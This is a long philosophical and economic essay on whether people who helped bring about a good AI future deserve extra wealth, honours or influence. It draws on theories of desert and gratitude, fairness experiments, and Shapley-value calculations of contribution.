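# Do people who help bring about a good future with AI deserve special benefits?

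## What is being claimed, by whom, and on what grounds

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives and the result is very good for humanity, some people will have done more than others to bring that about, by building the systems, funding them, making them safe, regulating them or holding them back until they were ready. Whether those people should receive more than everyone else is a new version of some old questions. Philosophers have long argued over whether good deeds earn rewards, and economists over who should pay for things that benefit everybody. The question already has practical consequences, because AI companies issue shares whose long-run value depends on the answer, and people who write plans for the future have begun to give their answers as percentages.

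Three hypothetical people are alive in 2045, after everything has gone well. The first is a researcher who started in 2012 on a modest salary from a charity and worked out how to check whether an AI system was hiding its aims. Her method turned out to matter a great deal, but she owns no part of anything that came of it. The second founded a company that built the systems, and he owns 2% of it. He pressed ahead through the 2020s although he privately put the chance that such a system would kill everybody at one in ten. The third is a campaigner who spent those years trying to stop him. Her movement won an eighteen-month delay to one system, during which testers found a fault that could have been disastrous.

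A bus driver in the same city did nothing in particular about AI. She is as safe as the researcher, the founder and the campaigner, and she has a share of the new wealth. What do she and the billions of people like her owe those three?

A contributor is anyone whose actions made the good outcome more likely, whether by building, funding, regulating or slowing AI, or by warning about it. This clearly includes the researcher and the campaigner. The founder is a harder case, because he isn't a contributor if his haste raised the chance of disaster by more than his company's work lowered it. A premium is whatever a contributor receives beyond the share that everyone receives. If everyone in 2045 gets a million dollars a year and the researcher gets a million and a half, her premium is half a million. The size of the common share is a separate question, and people can agree that it should be generous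 while disagreeing completely about premiums.

### What a premium could consist of

Thanks and honours are the benefits that take the least from other people. A bus driver loses almost nothing when a researcher gets a medal or a place in the history books, and someone who would refuse the researcher any extra money might still want her to have a statue.

Ordinary wealth, meaning money to spend on oneself, is harder to judge, because its worth depends on how rich everyone else has become. The most detailed picture of a rich future is *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project recommend rather than predict. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) until 2040, while less powerful systems make the economy grow enormously fast. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a guide by the blogger Scott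 Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes a dividend for every citizen that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. At that level, a million-dollar bonus, which would transform the researcher's life today, equals less than eight months of the bus driver's dividend.

The third possible benefit is a larger share of very large future resources, such as galaxies. Almost all the resources that anyone can ever use lie outside the solar system, as *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out, so the rules for owning them matter more than the rules for owning anything on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 forum post, argues that extra floor space in a mansion soon stops being worth much, but extra usable energy can power the computing that runs a person's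 mind, and so extend their life. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, so the founder with a thousand could live roughly a thousand times as long as the bus driver with one. If people will value their trillionth year about as much as their thousandth, which nobody is in a position to know, this benefit would matter far more than a luxury.

Influence means having a say over what powerful AI systems and future institutions do, as distinct from having wealth to spend on oneself. The founder would have influence if he sat on a committee that set an AI's aims. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that a superintelligence act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought longer. Under that proposal, the founder would have no more influence than the bus driver.

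Resources are easy to distinguish from influence when they are houses and holidays, but the distinction gets less clear as the resources grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence and the allocation of resources in space as two separate challenges. Yet *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* includes a warning that a single country or company could gain more power than the rest of the world combined just by acquiring resources within our solar system. A commenter on the *Contra* post argues that property is power, and that people with more of it can spend it on getting the laws they want. So anyone who proposes to reward contributors with galaxies while denying them extra influence needs to explain how the two would stay separate.

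### Four claims that people run together

"The founder deserves his fortune" can mean several things, and the arguments for and against it depend on which one the speaker means.

The claim may be about desert, which means being worthy of a benefit because of what one did or is, whether or not any rule promises it. A stranger who pulls a child out of a river deserves thanks even though nobody promised to thank her. The case of a researcher who helps bring about a good future with AI seems similar.

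The claim may instead be about entitlement, which rests on existing rules, contracts or promises. Someone who buys a winning lottery ticket is entitled to the prize but has done nothing to deserve it. The founder has this kind of entitlement through his shares and any votes attached to them. The researcher and the campaigner have none, because nobody signed an agreement with them.

A different claim is that special benefits are useful. Police sometimes pay a burglar to inform on the rest of his gang. He does not deserve the money, and he had no right to it before the offer, but paying him may still be a good idea. Similarly, a fund set up in 2015 for people who made AI safer might have drawn more talented people into AI safety, whether or not they deserved the money.

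The weakest claim is that a premium is merely allowed, meaning that giving one wrongs nobody. The public might vote to give the campaigner a house because people feel like it, and she would have no grounds for complaint if they voted against it. Even this claim can fail if the house comes out of something that other people have a right to.

People who argue about AI make all of these claims, and it is often hard to tell which one they are making. *AI 2040* has an epilogue about dividing up space, which, according to the *Contra* post, sketches a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The post objects that people facing a permanently frozen ranking of rich and poor will accumulate as much as they can rather than be good in the hope of a prize, and that a scheme for rewarding altruists is unusually easy to game. Both objections are about whether the prize would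 be useful. Someone who thinks the researcher deserves a premium could accept that the prize would motivate hardly anyone and still want her to have it. The gaming objection also matters to people who care about desert, because a prize that goes to whoever looked most altruistic will miss some of the people who deserved it.

People have tried to act on the usefulness claim. In a discussion of *Retroactive funding for alignment* (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), one participant recalls a roughly two-year effort to start a market that would pay for good work afterwards, for instance once humanity had survived a year with highly capable AI. The scheme needed wealthy backers to commit to paying later, and the organisers could not find any after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. This failure is weak evidence about whether the work deserved payment.

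The case for rewarding people because it is useful also has a time limit, unlike the case based on desert. In the comments on *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), one commenter argues that once a society has discovered all possible technology, it has little reason left to reward innovation, though the commenter calls the argument "quite leaky". If it is even roughly right, the usual defence of high rewards, that they keep talented people working, will be gone by 2045. The founder could still say that the expectation of a reward motivated him in 2025, but not that paying him in 2045 will get anything more built.

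Some of the best-known arguments are forecasts and make none of these four claims. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises one of them. In this forecast, after AI takes over all work, including starting companies, nobody can increase their share of total wealth by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same rate of return. Each person's share therefore stays about where it was when the change came, which means the founder stays rich and the researcher never catches up.

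*On owning galaxies* argues against that forecast on the grounds that property rights depend on somebody with the power to enforce them, and superintelligence would upset every existing arrangement of power. It also questions whether existing property rights ought to survive. An AI that really had humanity's interests at heart, it argues, would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed at the time, and it asks why the people accelerating AI expect galaxies as their reward. Alexander replied in the comments that companies might quite possibly succeed in training AI to follow a published specification that told it to serve users and obey the law. Money might then keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and invested in the existing order, and partly because nobody would have time to change it.

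That is a reasonable argument that the founder may keep his fortune, but it gives him no reason to think he should.

### Why the size of the gain matters

Societies have long rewarded inventors and lifeboat crews without much philosophical difficulty. A few features of the AI case make that practice harder to copy.

A good future with AI would benefit a very large number of people. A footnote to *AI 2040* puts the rise in the average person's real wealth over the 2030s at about 200-fold, and people not yet born would inherit whatever follows. Part of this benefit is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Avoiding catastrophe is an example. Nobody can exclude a bus driver from a world in which AI did not kill everyone, and her safety does not reduce anyone else's. But this also means that nobody could have sold her that safety,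 so no market price shows what a researcher's work was worth to her. Galaxies are different, because any that a founder owns are unavailable to others. If some people received extra galaxies as a reward, others would get fewer, and many of those others will not yet exist when the galaxies are divided.

Another is that some contributors also put everyone in danger. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows his own group's cautious plan. They describe this as "playing Russian roulette with everyone", and add that every alternative is worse. If catastrophe means that everybody dies, a 15% risk to eight billion people amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths. Kokotajlo's estimate is one informed person's guess, and others would put the risk much lower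 or much higher, but even a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths. The bus driver never agreed to any of this. A man who speeds through a village to deliver medicine and happens to hit nobody has done some good, but he has also risked the villagers' lives without their consent, and it would be odd to settle his reward by looking only at the medicine. The founder is in a similar position, while the campaigner is more like someone who tried to get the driver to slow down.

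One reader, commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A*, calculates that an equal claim on space would give each person about a ten-billionth of all reachable resources. Suppose that some part is first set aside and divided evenly among the contributors, and that ten billion people, contributors included, share the rest equally.

| Part set aside | Number of contributors | Each contributor's premium, in ordinary shares | What everyone gives up |
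|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | about 11,000 | a tenth of an equal share |
| 10% | 10 million | about 110 | a tenth of an equal share |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | about 100 | a thousandth of an equal share |
| 0.1% | 10 million | about 1 | a thousandth of an equal share |

In the third row, the bus driver would hardly notice what she had given up, and the researcher would own a hundred times as much as she does. Supporters of premiums can truthfully say that they cost almost nothing, while opponents can say that the same premiums create a new aristocracy, one that lives a hundred times as long if the lifespan argument is right. Who counts as a contributor matters as much as the size of the fund. A list of ten million people might include every safety researcher, regulator and donor, along with many of the campaigner's volunteers, while a list of 100,000 would probably leave out most of those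 volunteers.

Six grounds might support special benefits: desert, measured contribution (what each person actually added), fair sharing of the cost of a public good, bargaining between builders and the public, incentives, and ownership under existing law. They do not all favour the same people. Existing law gives the founder of an AI company a great deal and a campaigner nothing, while desert may well favour the campaigner.

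## Desert and gratitude: does doing great good earn a reward?

Whether the campaigner deserves more than the founder depends on what the reward would be for, and people who make desert claims often leave that out. "You deserve a raise," for example, gives no reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert* gives a fuller version, in which an employee deserves a raise from her boss, on a particular date, because of her hard work. A full claim about the researcher would likewise name who deserves something, what she deserves, who ought to provide it, and the basis, meaning the fact about her that makes her worthy of it.

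Joel Feinberg's essay "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963), which shaped much of the later work on desert, describes it as a kind of fit between a person and the way others treat her. He argued that the basis for desert must be something about that person, either a quality she has or something she did, and that different kinds of treatment need different bases. The fastest sprinter deserves the gold medal, but her speed gives her no claim to a professorship. Someone who saves lives plainly deserves thanks and honours. It is much less clear why working out how to catch a deceptive AI would make anyone deserve a thousand galaxies, and the size of the achievement isn't enough to explain it.

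It is also unclear who should pay. A boss ought to give the raise because he benefited from the work and controls the wages. The researcher worked for a charity that may have closed by 2045, and her work benefited everyone alive and everyone born later. If humanity ought to reward her, the reward comes out of resources that everyone shares, so the bus driver pays for part of it.

### Effort, sacrifice, intention and results

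Two more researchers make the possible bases for deserving a reward easier to compare. Ruth spent fifteen years on a technique for reading an AI system's aims from its internal workings. She turned down much better-paid jobs, and she cared about the survival of humanity more than anything else. The technique turned out not to work. Colin joined a safety team for six months because the office was near his flat. He ran the wrong test, and it exposed a fault that would have killed millions of people.

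If desert depends on effort, Ruth deserves a great deal and Colin almost nothing. George Sher's defense of effort in *Desert* (1987) is roughly that people's lives consist of their time and energy, so when they work hard for something, they give it a value it would not otherwise have had, and it is good that they should get it. On this account, hard workers deserve the thing they were working for. But Ruth was working for a safe future, and she has one, along with everybody else. Sher's account doesn't show that her fifteen years of work also entitle her to money, which she was never after.

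Rewarding effort also wouldn't single out the people who helped with AI. If the bus driver worked double shifts for the same fifteen years, a society that rewarded effort would have to reward her too. The size of the reward would not depend on whether anyone had made the future safer.

Sacrifice is a better ground for giving Ruth money. Suppose she earned $60,000 a year for fifteen years when she could have earned $300,000, so she gave up $3.6 million. Feinberg thought that people who do dangerous, unpleasant or otherwise burdensome work can deserve extra income as compensation. He pointed out that this is egalitarian, because compensation only brings people back level with everyone else. In the *AI 2040* scenario, $3.6 million is a little over two years of the citizens' dividend at its 2035 level, and once Ruth has received it she has no further claim. Colin gave up nothing, and the founder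 took risks with his career but ended up far ahead, so neither has a loss to make up.

Most people would admire Ruth more than Colin, because she meant to protect people and he meant to shorten his journey to work. Paying for good intentions is harder than admiring them. In *Desert and merit*, Miller (1998) mentions the general worry about desert that nobody can see inside other people's heads. Leaders of AI companies often say that they are building the technology so that it goes well, and some of them surely mean it, but a fund that paid for good intentions would also pay those who only sounded sincere. Hoping also takes no effort, and the bus driver may have hoped for a good outcome as sincerely as Ruth did.

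If desert depends on results, Colin deserves a fortune and Ruth deserves nothing. Most prizes work this way, and no committee gives a Nobel Prize for fifteen years of work that led nowhere. But Colin's fortune would be hard to defend to anyone who knew about the mistake. Miller, who thinks desert has a real place in justice, handles such cases in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) by separating luck in a performance from luck in getting the chance to perform. An archer does not deserve the prize if a gust of wind carries his wild shot into the bull's-eye. But a soldier who shows great courage under fire deserves his medal, even though other soldiers who might have been just as brave never came under fire.

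Colin made his discovery by luck. The researcher who started in 2012 was lucky too, because she happened to have the right training when hardly anyone else worked on the problem, but she worked out the method herself. On Miller's view, she can deserve a reward for it, while Colin can't deserve much of one.

Research often involves a kind of luck that is harder to classify. Suppose a hundred equally able people each try a different approach to the same problem. Only one approach will work, and nobody can know in advance which. The woman who succeeds has done excellent work, and no outside event helped her, but the other 99 have done equally good work. A fund of $100 million could give everything to her or $1 million to each of the hundred. People who think rewards should depend on what someone could control have good reason to choose the equal split. They would then have good reason to pay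 Ruth as well, provided Ruth's approach was sensible when she started. Paying for sensible attempts makes the list of contributors much longer and each premium much smaller.

### Rawls on talent and effort

John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that none of these bases could justify a larger share of wealth. According to *Desert (philosophy)*, he attributed talents such as high intelligence to a "natural lottery" for which nobody can claim credit, so the researcher did nothing to deserve her gift for mathematics. He said the same of effort, because the character that enables people to work hard depends a great deal on a fortunate family and childhood. By this reasoning, she deserves neither her talent nor her perseverance, and so does not deserve the extra income they bring her.

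Rawls still thought that people should receive what fair rules have led them to expect, and the founder may have legitimate expectations about his shares. But Rawls compared designing an economy to reward moral worth with inventing property in order to punish thieves. Just as nobody can be a thief until there are rules about who owns what, nobody has a claim to a particular income until there are rules about income. Rawls's own rule allows unequal incomes only where they benefit the worst off. Once AI does nearly all the work, a premium for past work would hardly do that, so on Rawls's theory the researcher would get the same share as the bus driver unless somebody had promised her more.

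Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), replied that people need not deserve the things that make them deserving. Someone who pulls a child out of a river deserves thanks, even though she did not deserve her strong arms or the parents who paid for her swimming lessons. If every basis for desert had to be deserved in turn, nobody could deserve anything, and no murderer would deserve punishment.

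This reply works well for thanks but less well for wealth. Samuel Scheffler, in *Justice and Desert in Liberal Theory* (2000), defended Rawls by arguing that economic shares differ from punishments because each person's share depends on everyone else's. Unlike thanking the swimmer, giving the researcher a galaxy takes something away from other people, so we can't decide whether she should have it by looking only at her and what she did.

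Sher gave a different answer in a 1979 article on effort and ability. He argued that an undeserved advantage spoils someone's claim only if other people could not have done the same thing without it, and that many people with less talent could have matched a talented rival by trying harder. That is plausible for many jobs. But the bus driver probably could not have worked out how to tell whether an AI was hiding its aims, however hard she tried, though she could have gone to the campaigner's meetings or given ten dollars a month. So Sher's answer defends rewards for volunteers and small donors better than it defends rewards for a brilliant researcher, who would get the larger premium under almost any scheme.

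Feinberg's view that desert does not depend on institutions raises a further difficulty for Rawls. People often criticise rules for rewarding the wrong person. If the law in 2045 gave the founder trillions and the researcher nothing, many people would say that she deserved better, even though the law had promised her nothing. Rawls could criticise the same law, but because it did too little for the worst off. He would give the founder's money to the bus driver, while a believer in desert would give at least some of it to the researcher.

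### Mankiw's "just deserts"

In *Defending the One Percent* (2013), the economist N. Gregory Mankiw argues that people should receive pay in line with what they contribute to society, a principle he calls "just deserts". He avoids asking who is worthy in any deeper sense. He imagines a society in which everyone has the same income until an entrepreneur creates something everybody wants, as Steve Jobs did with the iPod. Each person chooses to pay, say, $100 for it, which leaves every buyer better off and makes the entrepreneur enormously rich. Mankiw sees no injustice in that.

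In a perfectly competitive market, he adds, workers earn their marginal product, the amount by which total output would fall if they stopped working. Real markets depart from this ideal, and he accepts that governments should correct them. Someone who harms third parties should pay a tax that reflects the damage, and someone who benefits strangers for free should get a subsidy.

The researcher seems just like the entrepreneur, except that she charged strangers nothing for the benefit she gave them. Suppose her method reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in ten thousand, and each person would have paid $100 for this, which values their own life at $1 million. Across eight billion people, that comes to $800 billion.

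By the same calculation, if the founder's haste raised the chance of everyone dying by one in ten thousand, a thousandth of the risk he privately believed in, he owes $100 to every person on Earth. If his company is worth $10 trillion, his 2% is worth $200 billion, a quarter of what he owes. To defend his fortune on Mankiw's principle, a founder has to show that his company did not add to the danger overall.

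In Mankiw's story, the result seems fair in large part because every buyer chose to buy. The bus driver never chose to buy safety, so charging her $100 under this principle needs some further justification, such as a duty to share the cost of public goods.

The price of someone's work also depends on how many other people can do it. If a thousand others could have found the same method, an employer would have paid the researcher an ordinary salary for the same hours and the same lives saved. Friedrich Hayek, also a defender of markets, argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that market pay reflects the value of people's services to others, which often has little to do with merit. He did not consider this a fault. If several people were each indispensable, each can claim the whole gain as their own contribution, so their claims add up to several times what there is to share.

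Mankiw also answers Rawls. Nobody deserves two healthy kidneys, but few people think the state may take one for a patient who needs it. So people can have a right to keep an advantage they don't deserve. This is a decent argument for letting people keep what they already have. It does not help the researcher, because nobody proposes to take anything from her, and she would be asking for an extra share of common resources.

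### What gratitude requires

Someone who rejects every argument for paying the researcher may still think the bus driver owes her gratitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being grateful that something happened, such as good weather on a wedding day, from being grateful to someone for what they did. In 2045 the bus driver has good reason to be grateful that Colin ran the wrong test, but it would be odd for her to be very grateful to him. One of the encyclopedia's examples is gratitude to someone who, like Ruth, tried to help and failed.

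People can also deserve gratitude for holding back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, Saul Smilansky argued that people should sometimes be grateful to others for not harming them, for instance when holding back took effort and sacrifice. One example would be an executive who gave up a year's profit so that testers could finish their work.

A grateful person recognises that somebody helped and meant to help, feels goodwill towards them, and is ready to help them in return. If the researcher fell ill and needed something, the people she had protected would have a special reason to provide it. But gratitude does not require a payment equal to the benefit. Parents do not owe their child's rescuer the child's expected lifetime earnings, for example.

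It is also hard to treat gratitude as a debt that a benefactor can collect. Christopher Wellman, as McConnell (2023) describes his view, argues that gratitude is not a duty. When someone fails to do a duty, outsiders may usually step in, and the law can often enforce it, but Wellman thinks outsiders should not interfere with someone who is merely ungrateful. He cites Claudia Card, who holds that a benefactor deserves a grateful response but has no right to it. McConnell agrees that something seems wrong when a benefactor demands repayment.

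A premium that the state pays out of common resources comes close to this sort of enforcement, because the bus driver has to pay her share whether or not she feels grateful. Hardly anybody complains when states spend taxes on medals and pensions for war heroes, but those sums are small. The larger the premium, the more it looks like debt collection rather than public thanks.

High pay weakens the founder's claim to gratitude. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), argued that people owe a debt of gratitude only if their benefactor made a special effort or sacrifice, did not act for disqualifying reasons such as self-interest, and did not force the benefit on them. The founder would struggle to meet any of these conditions. Most people seem to be less demanding. *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology* reports that only 1–2% of people think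 a benefactor must have gone beyond the call of duty, and *Gratitude, Rights, and Moral Standouts* (2017) defends the view that people can owe gratitude even for a benefit they had a right to. Patients thank nurses, who are paid for their work, so the public can also owe thanks to a regulator or to a safety engineer on an AI company's payroll. But very high pay makes motives hard to read, because the founder had good reason to do the same things for the money. His claim would be stronger if he had paid for safety at a time when it was expensive.

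Putting other people in danger weakens the claim to a reward further. The villagers would owe the man who sped past them with the medicine less gratitude than they would owe a lifeboat crew, and he might owe them an apology. If the founder is right that somebody was going to speed through the village anyway, and that the others would have driven worse, he deserves much of that gratitude after all. But everyone in a race can believe that about the others, and villagers who had no say can fairly expect better evidence than his opinion.

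### How people divide other people's money

Much of this argument rests on what seems fair in imaginary cases, but economists have also studied how people divide real money between strangers. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden hired 1,334 people online to do three short tasks each and paired them at random for each task, making 2,001 pairs. One worker in each pair provisionally received $6 and the other received nothing. A "spectator" with no money at stake could then move some or all of the $6 to the other worker. The study used 1,000 spectators from the United States and 1,000 from Norway, each group roughly representative of its country's adults by age, gender and region.

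Each spectator faced one of three situations, chosen at random. In the first, a lottery had decided which worker got the $6. In the second, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had decided, but if the spectator moved money, the lucky worker lost two dollars for every dollar the other gained. The table shows how many spectators left both workers with the same amount.

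| Who got the $6 | Americans who equalised | Norwegians who equalised |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| The more productive worker | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| The winner of a lottery, with wasteful transfers | 58.1% | 76.0% |

Performance made a big difference in both countries, and waste made hardly any. The spectators also knew that the researchers had not announced the $6 payment in advance, so it could not have motivated anyone and nobody had been promised it. Incentives and entitlement therefore don't easily explain why so many spectators let the better worker keep more. This is fairly good evidence that many people believe in rewarding good work after the fact.

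Each spectator saw only one situation, so Almås and colleagues estimated people's principles by comparing the groups. Egalitarians, who would split the money equally even when one worker had done better, made up 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians. Those they called libertarians, who would leave everything with the winner of a lottery, made up 29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians. Meritocrats, who accept unequal pay for unequal performance but not for luck, made up 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians, a difference that was not statistically significant.

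The same group, joined by Erik Sørensen, then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. They measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the gap between their incomes divided by the total, so 0 is an equal split and 1 means one person has everything. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports that spectators left an average of 0.366 when luck had decided the incomes and 0.678 when performance had. Inequality was thus 85% higher when performance decided, but Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, points out that this does not mean 85% of people supported unequal pay. Wasting half of whatever the spectators transferred raised inequality by only 14%.

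Rutar reports that 37% of people worldwide were meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (rounded). Canada had the largest share of meritocrats, at 70%, and China the largest share of libertarians, at 71%.

Only the meritocrats, a little over a third of the total, seem to care about performance at all. Every pair started with one worker holding all the money, and the libertarians simply left it there. In 2045, the equivalent would be to let the founder keep his shares and give the researcher nothing. A premium for the researcher would involve starting from an equal split and moving money towards the better worker, which no spectator had to do. Even some meritocrats might be unwilling to take money from the bus driver to reward performance. The results therefore don't show that the two groups together, about three-quarters of humanity, would approve of premiums for contributors.

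Meritocrats might not agree about the founder either. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) found that people worldwide think luck plays a greater role than merit in producing inequality. One meritocrat might credit the founder's success to years of good judgement, while another might credit it to being at the right university in the right year and want to tax him heavily.

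People also seem to judge merit crudely. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* describes experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, in which spectators gave the winner of a competition about two-thirds of the money on average. They accepted more inequality when performance had decided the result than when luck had, even if the winner was ahead by the smallest possible margin. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct for the circumstances that shaped others' choices, because they cannot be sure what would have happened under equal circumstances. But *They Never Had a Chance* (Dong, Huang and Lien, 2022) found that judgements of merit do depend partly on what caused a difference in performance. A public that voted on premiums in 2045 might still give a fortune to one team and nothing to a rival that published a week later.

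The tiny stake of six dollars may matter less than one would expect. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes do not significantly change measured fairness preferences. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, combined experimental games with surveys in the United States and five European countries, and found that egalitarians, libertarians and meritocrats differed widely in their support for real tax and transfer policies. So people's choices over small sums seem to be related to their politics.

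Other differences from the AI case are more serious. The spectators gave up nothing of their own, whereas everyone who votes on a premium in 2045 will either be paying for it or hoping to receive it. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which pairs of Norwegian teenagers had each earned the same amount and either could propose how to divide the total. On average they offered the other person significantly less than half. None of the workers had put the spectators in danger, so the experiments don't show how people would treat a founder who had. Letting someone finish $6 ahead of a stranger is also very weak evidence about whether to let someone finish a thousand galaxies ahead of everyone else.

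The spectators also knew who had done better, because the researchers had measured each worker's output on a simple code-recognition task. Nobody will have a measurement like that of what the researcher, the founder and the campaigner contributed.

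## How much did any one person contribute?

An obvious way to measure the researcher's contribution is to take the value of the outcome with her help and subtract the value it would have had without her. This difference is her counterfactual contribution. If a stranger pulls a child out of a river when nobody else is near, the stranger's counterfactual contribution is the child's life, which seems right.

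The measure has the same problem as Mankiw's principle when several people were each indispensable. Suppose the good outcome is worth 120 and needed both the researcher's method and the founder's company. Without her method, his systems would have been too dangerous to use, and without his company, nobody would have built anything for her to check. If either had not taken part, the outcome would have been worth 0. By this measure, each of them contributed 120, so their contributions add up to 240, twice the value of the outcome.

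The claims can also add up to too little. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 0 and neither gets any credit.

The measure can lead well-meaning people to do less good. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can each do a small project worth 10, or they can all join a large one worth 100 that needs all of them. Someone who wants the largest counterfactual contribution will join the large project and claim credit for the full 100. If all twenty think this way, the world gets 100 when it could have had 200.

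### The Shapley value

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule. Each participant's share is the amount they would add by joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. If the researcher joins first, she adds nothing and the founder adds 120. If the founder joins first, the amounts are reversed. Each averages 60, and the two shares add up to the 120 they produced.

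The same method can divide a cost. Knight's *Cooperative Game Theory* gives the example of Alice and Bob sharing a taxi. Going home alone would cost Alice £5 and Bob £12, and her house is on the way to his. If Alice gets in first, she adds £5 to the fare and Bob adds £7. If Bob gets in first, he adds £12 and she adds nothing. Each pays the average of what they add, so Alice pays £2.50 and Bob pays £9.50.

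For larger groups, a formula is quicker than listing the orders. Let N be the set of all n participants, and let v(S) be the value that a smaller group S could produce without anybody else. The share of participant i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is what i adds by joining the group S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible arrival orders in which the members of S, and no one else, arrive before i.

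Shapley showed that only this rule has these four properties. The shares add up to the total. Two people who would add the same amount to any group get the same share. Someone who never adds anything gets nothing. If the same people take part in two separate projects, each person's share of the two together is the sum of their shares in each.

Now suppose that a rival company could have built the systems just as well as the founder's, so the outcome needed the researcher and either company. The three can arrive in six orders. The researcher adds the 120 in the four orders where she doesn't come first, so she gets four sixths of it, or 80. The founder adds the 120 only when the researcher arrives first and he arrives second, so he gets one sixth, or 20, and so does the rival.

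Suppose also that nobody could have built the systems without the public's permission. The four participants can arrive in 24 orders, and the founder now adds the 120 only when the researcher and the public arrive before him and the rival arrives after him. That happens in two orders, so his share is 120 × 2/24, or 10.

| Who counts as a participant | Researcher | Founder | Rival | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
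| Researcher and founder | 60 | 60 | | |
| Those two and a rival | 80 | 20 | 20 | |
| Those three and the public | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The founder did the same work in every row, but his share fell from 60 to 10 because of who else was on the list. Whether a capable rival existed is a question of fact, although people may disagree about the answer. It is harder to decide whether the public belongs on the list, because its contribution was to refrain from stopping the project, and plenty of others refrained too. Somebody who could have blown up the founder's data centre but chose not to was also necessary in this sense. If we add him, he gets 36 and the founder gets 6.

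Nobody would reward the bomber. The natural explanation, which seems correct, is that he had no right to blow anything up, while members of the public did have a right to refuse a risk to their lives. But then somebody has to decide who had a right to say no before anyone can calculate how much each person contributed.

### Splitting up to get more

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy, introduced the Shapley value to an online forum with an example about black holes. Every useful activity produces entropy, or disorder, which an advanced civilisation would have to put somewhere. A black hole is the best place, because its capacity for entropy grows with the square of its mass. People can therefore do more by pooling their matter in one black hole than by using separate ones.

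If Alice has 3 kg and Bob has 2 kg, Alice could use 9 units of capacity alone, Bob could use 4, and together they could use 25. Alice adds 9 if she goes first and 21 if she goes second, so her share is the average, 15. Bob adds 4 or 16, so his is 10. The shares are proportional to the mass each put in, which looks fair.

Several readers complained that the black hole distracted from the game theory, and one thought the averaging seemed arbitrary without reasons for it. Somebody raised a more serious difficulty by asking whether the shares would always match the masses. They wouldn't. If capacity grew with the cube of the mass, Alice and Bob would have 125 units to divide. The Shapley value would give them 72 and 53, while dividing by mass would give them 75 and 50.

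Dai then pointed out that people could take advantage of the difference by moving matter among themselves beforehand. Suppose the value is still the cube of the total mass, and Alice has 2 kg and Bob has 1 kg. Alice gets 17 and Bob gets 10. If Alice first gives 1 kg to her friend Eve, all three have the same mass and get 9 each. Alice and Eve now have 18 between them, and Bob has lost one unit, although nobody has added any matter.

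Sempere describes a charity that sends out vaccination reminders, which lead an extra 500,000 people to use clinics that the government has paid for. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000. Under any scheme that paid contributors in this way, a founder could increase his total payment by splitting his company into many subsidiaries that were each necessary.

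Another commenter pointed out that the calculation assumes a group's achievements don't depend on what people outside the group do, which is a bigger problem for AI than for black holes. In a race between AI companies, they do depend on it. A careful company working alone might achieve a great deal if its competitors slowed down and almost nothing if they sped up, so there is no single number for what it could have achieved without them.

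### Credit for doing good

Sempere mainly wanted to improve how altruists count their achievements. Suppose a life can be saved only if a charity delivers the treatment, an organisation evaluates the charity, a writer publicises it and a donor funds it, and each of them spends $5,000. Each can truthfully say that they saved a life for $5,000, but saving it cost $20,000 in total. The Shapley value gives each of them a quarter of the credit.

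The philosopher Toby Ord objected that choosing actions by their Shapley value can be a mistake. Suppose a project worth 15 needs two donations, and another donor has already made one and can't take it back. It would be better for you to complete that project than to fund a separate one worth 10, even though your Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5. A later commenter replied that an irrevocable payment is part of the circumstances, so a correct calculation credits you with the whole 15. This dispute is mostly about choosing what to do next. A fund that paid premiums in 2045 would be crediting past actions, and the Shapley value is easier to defend for that purpose.

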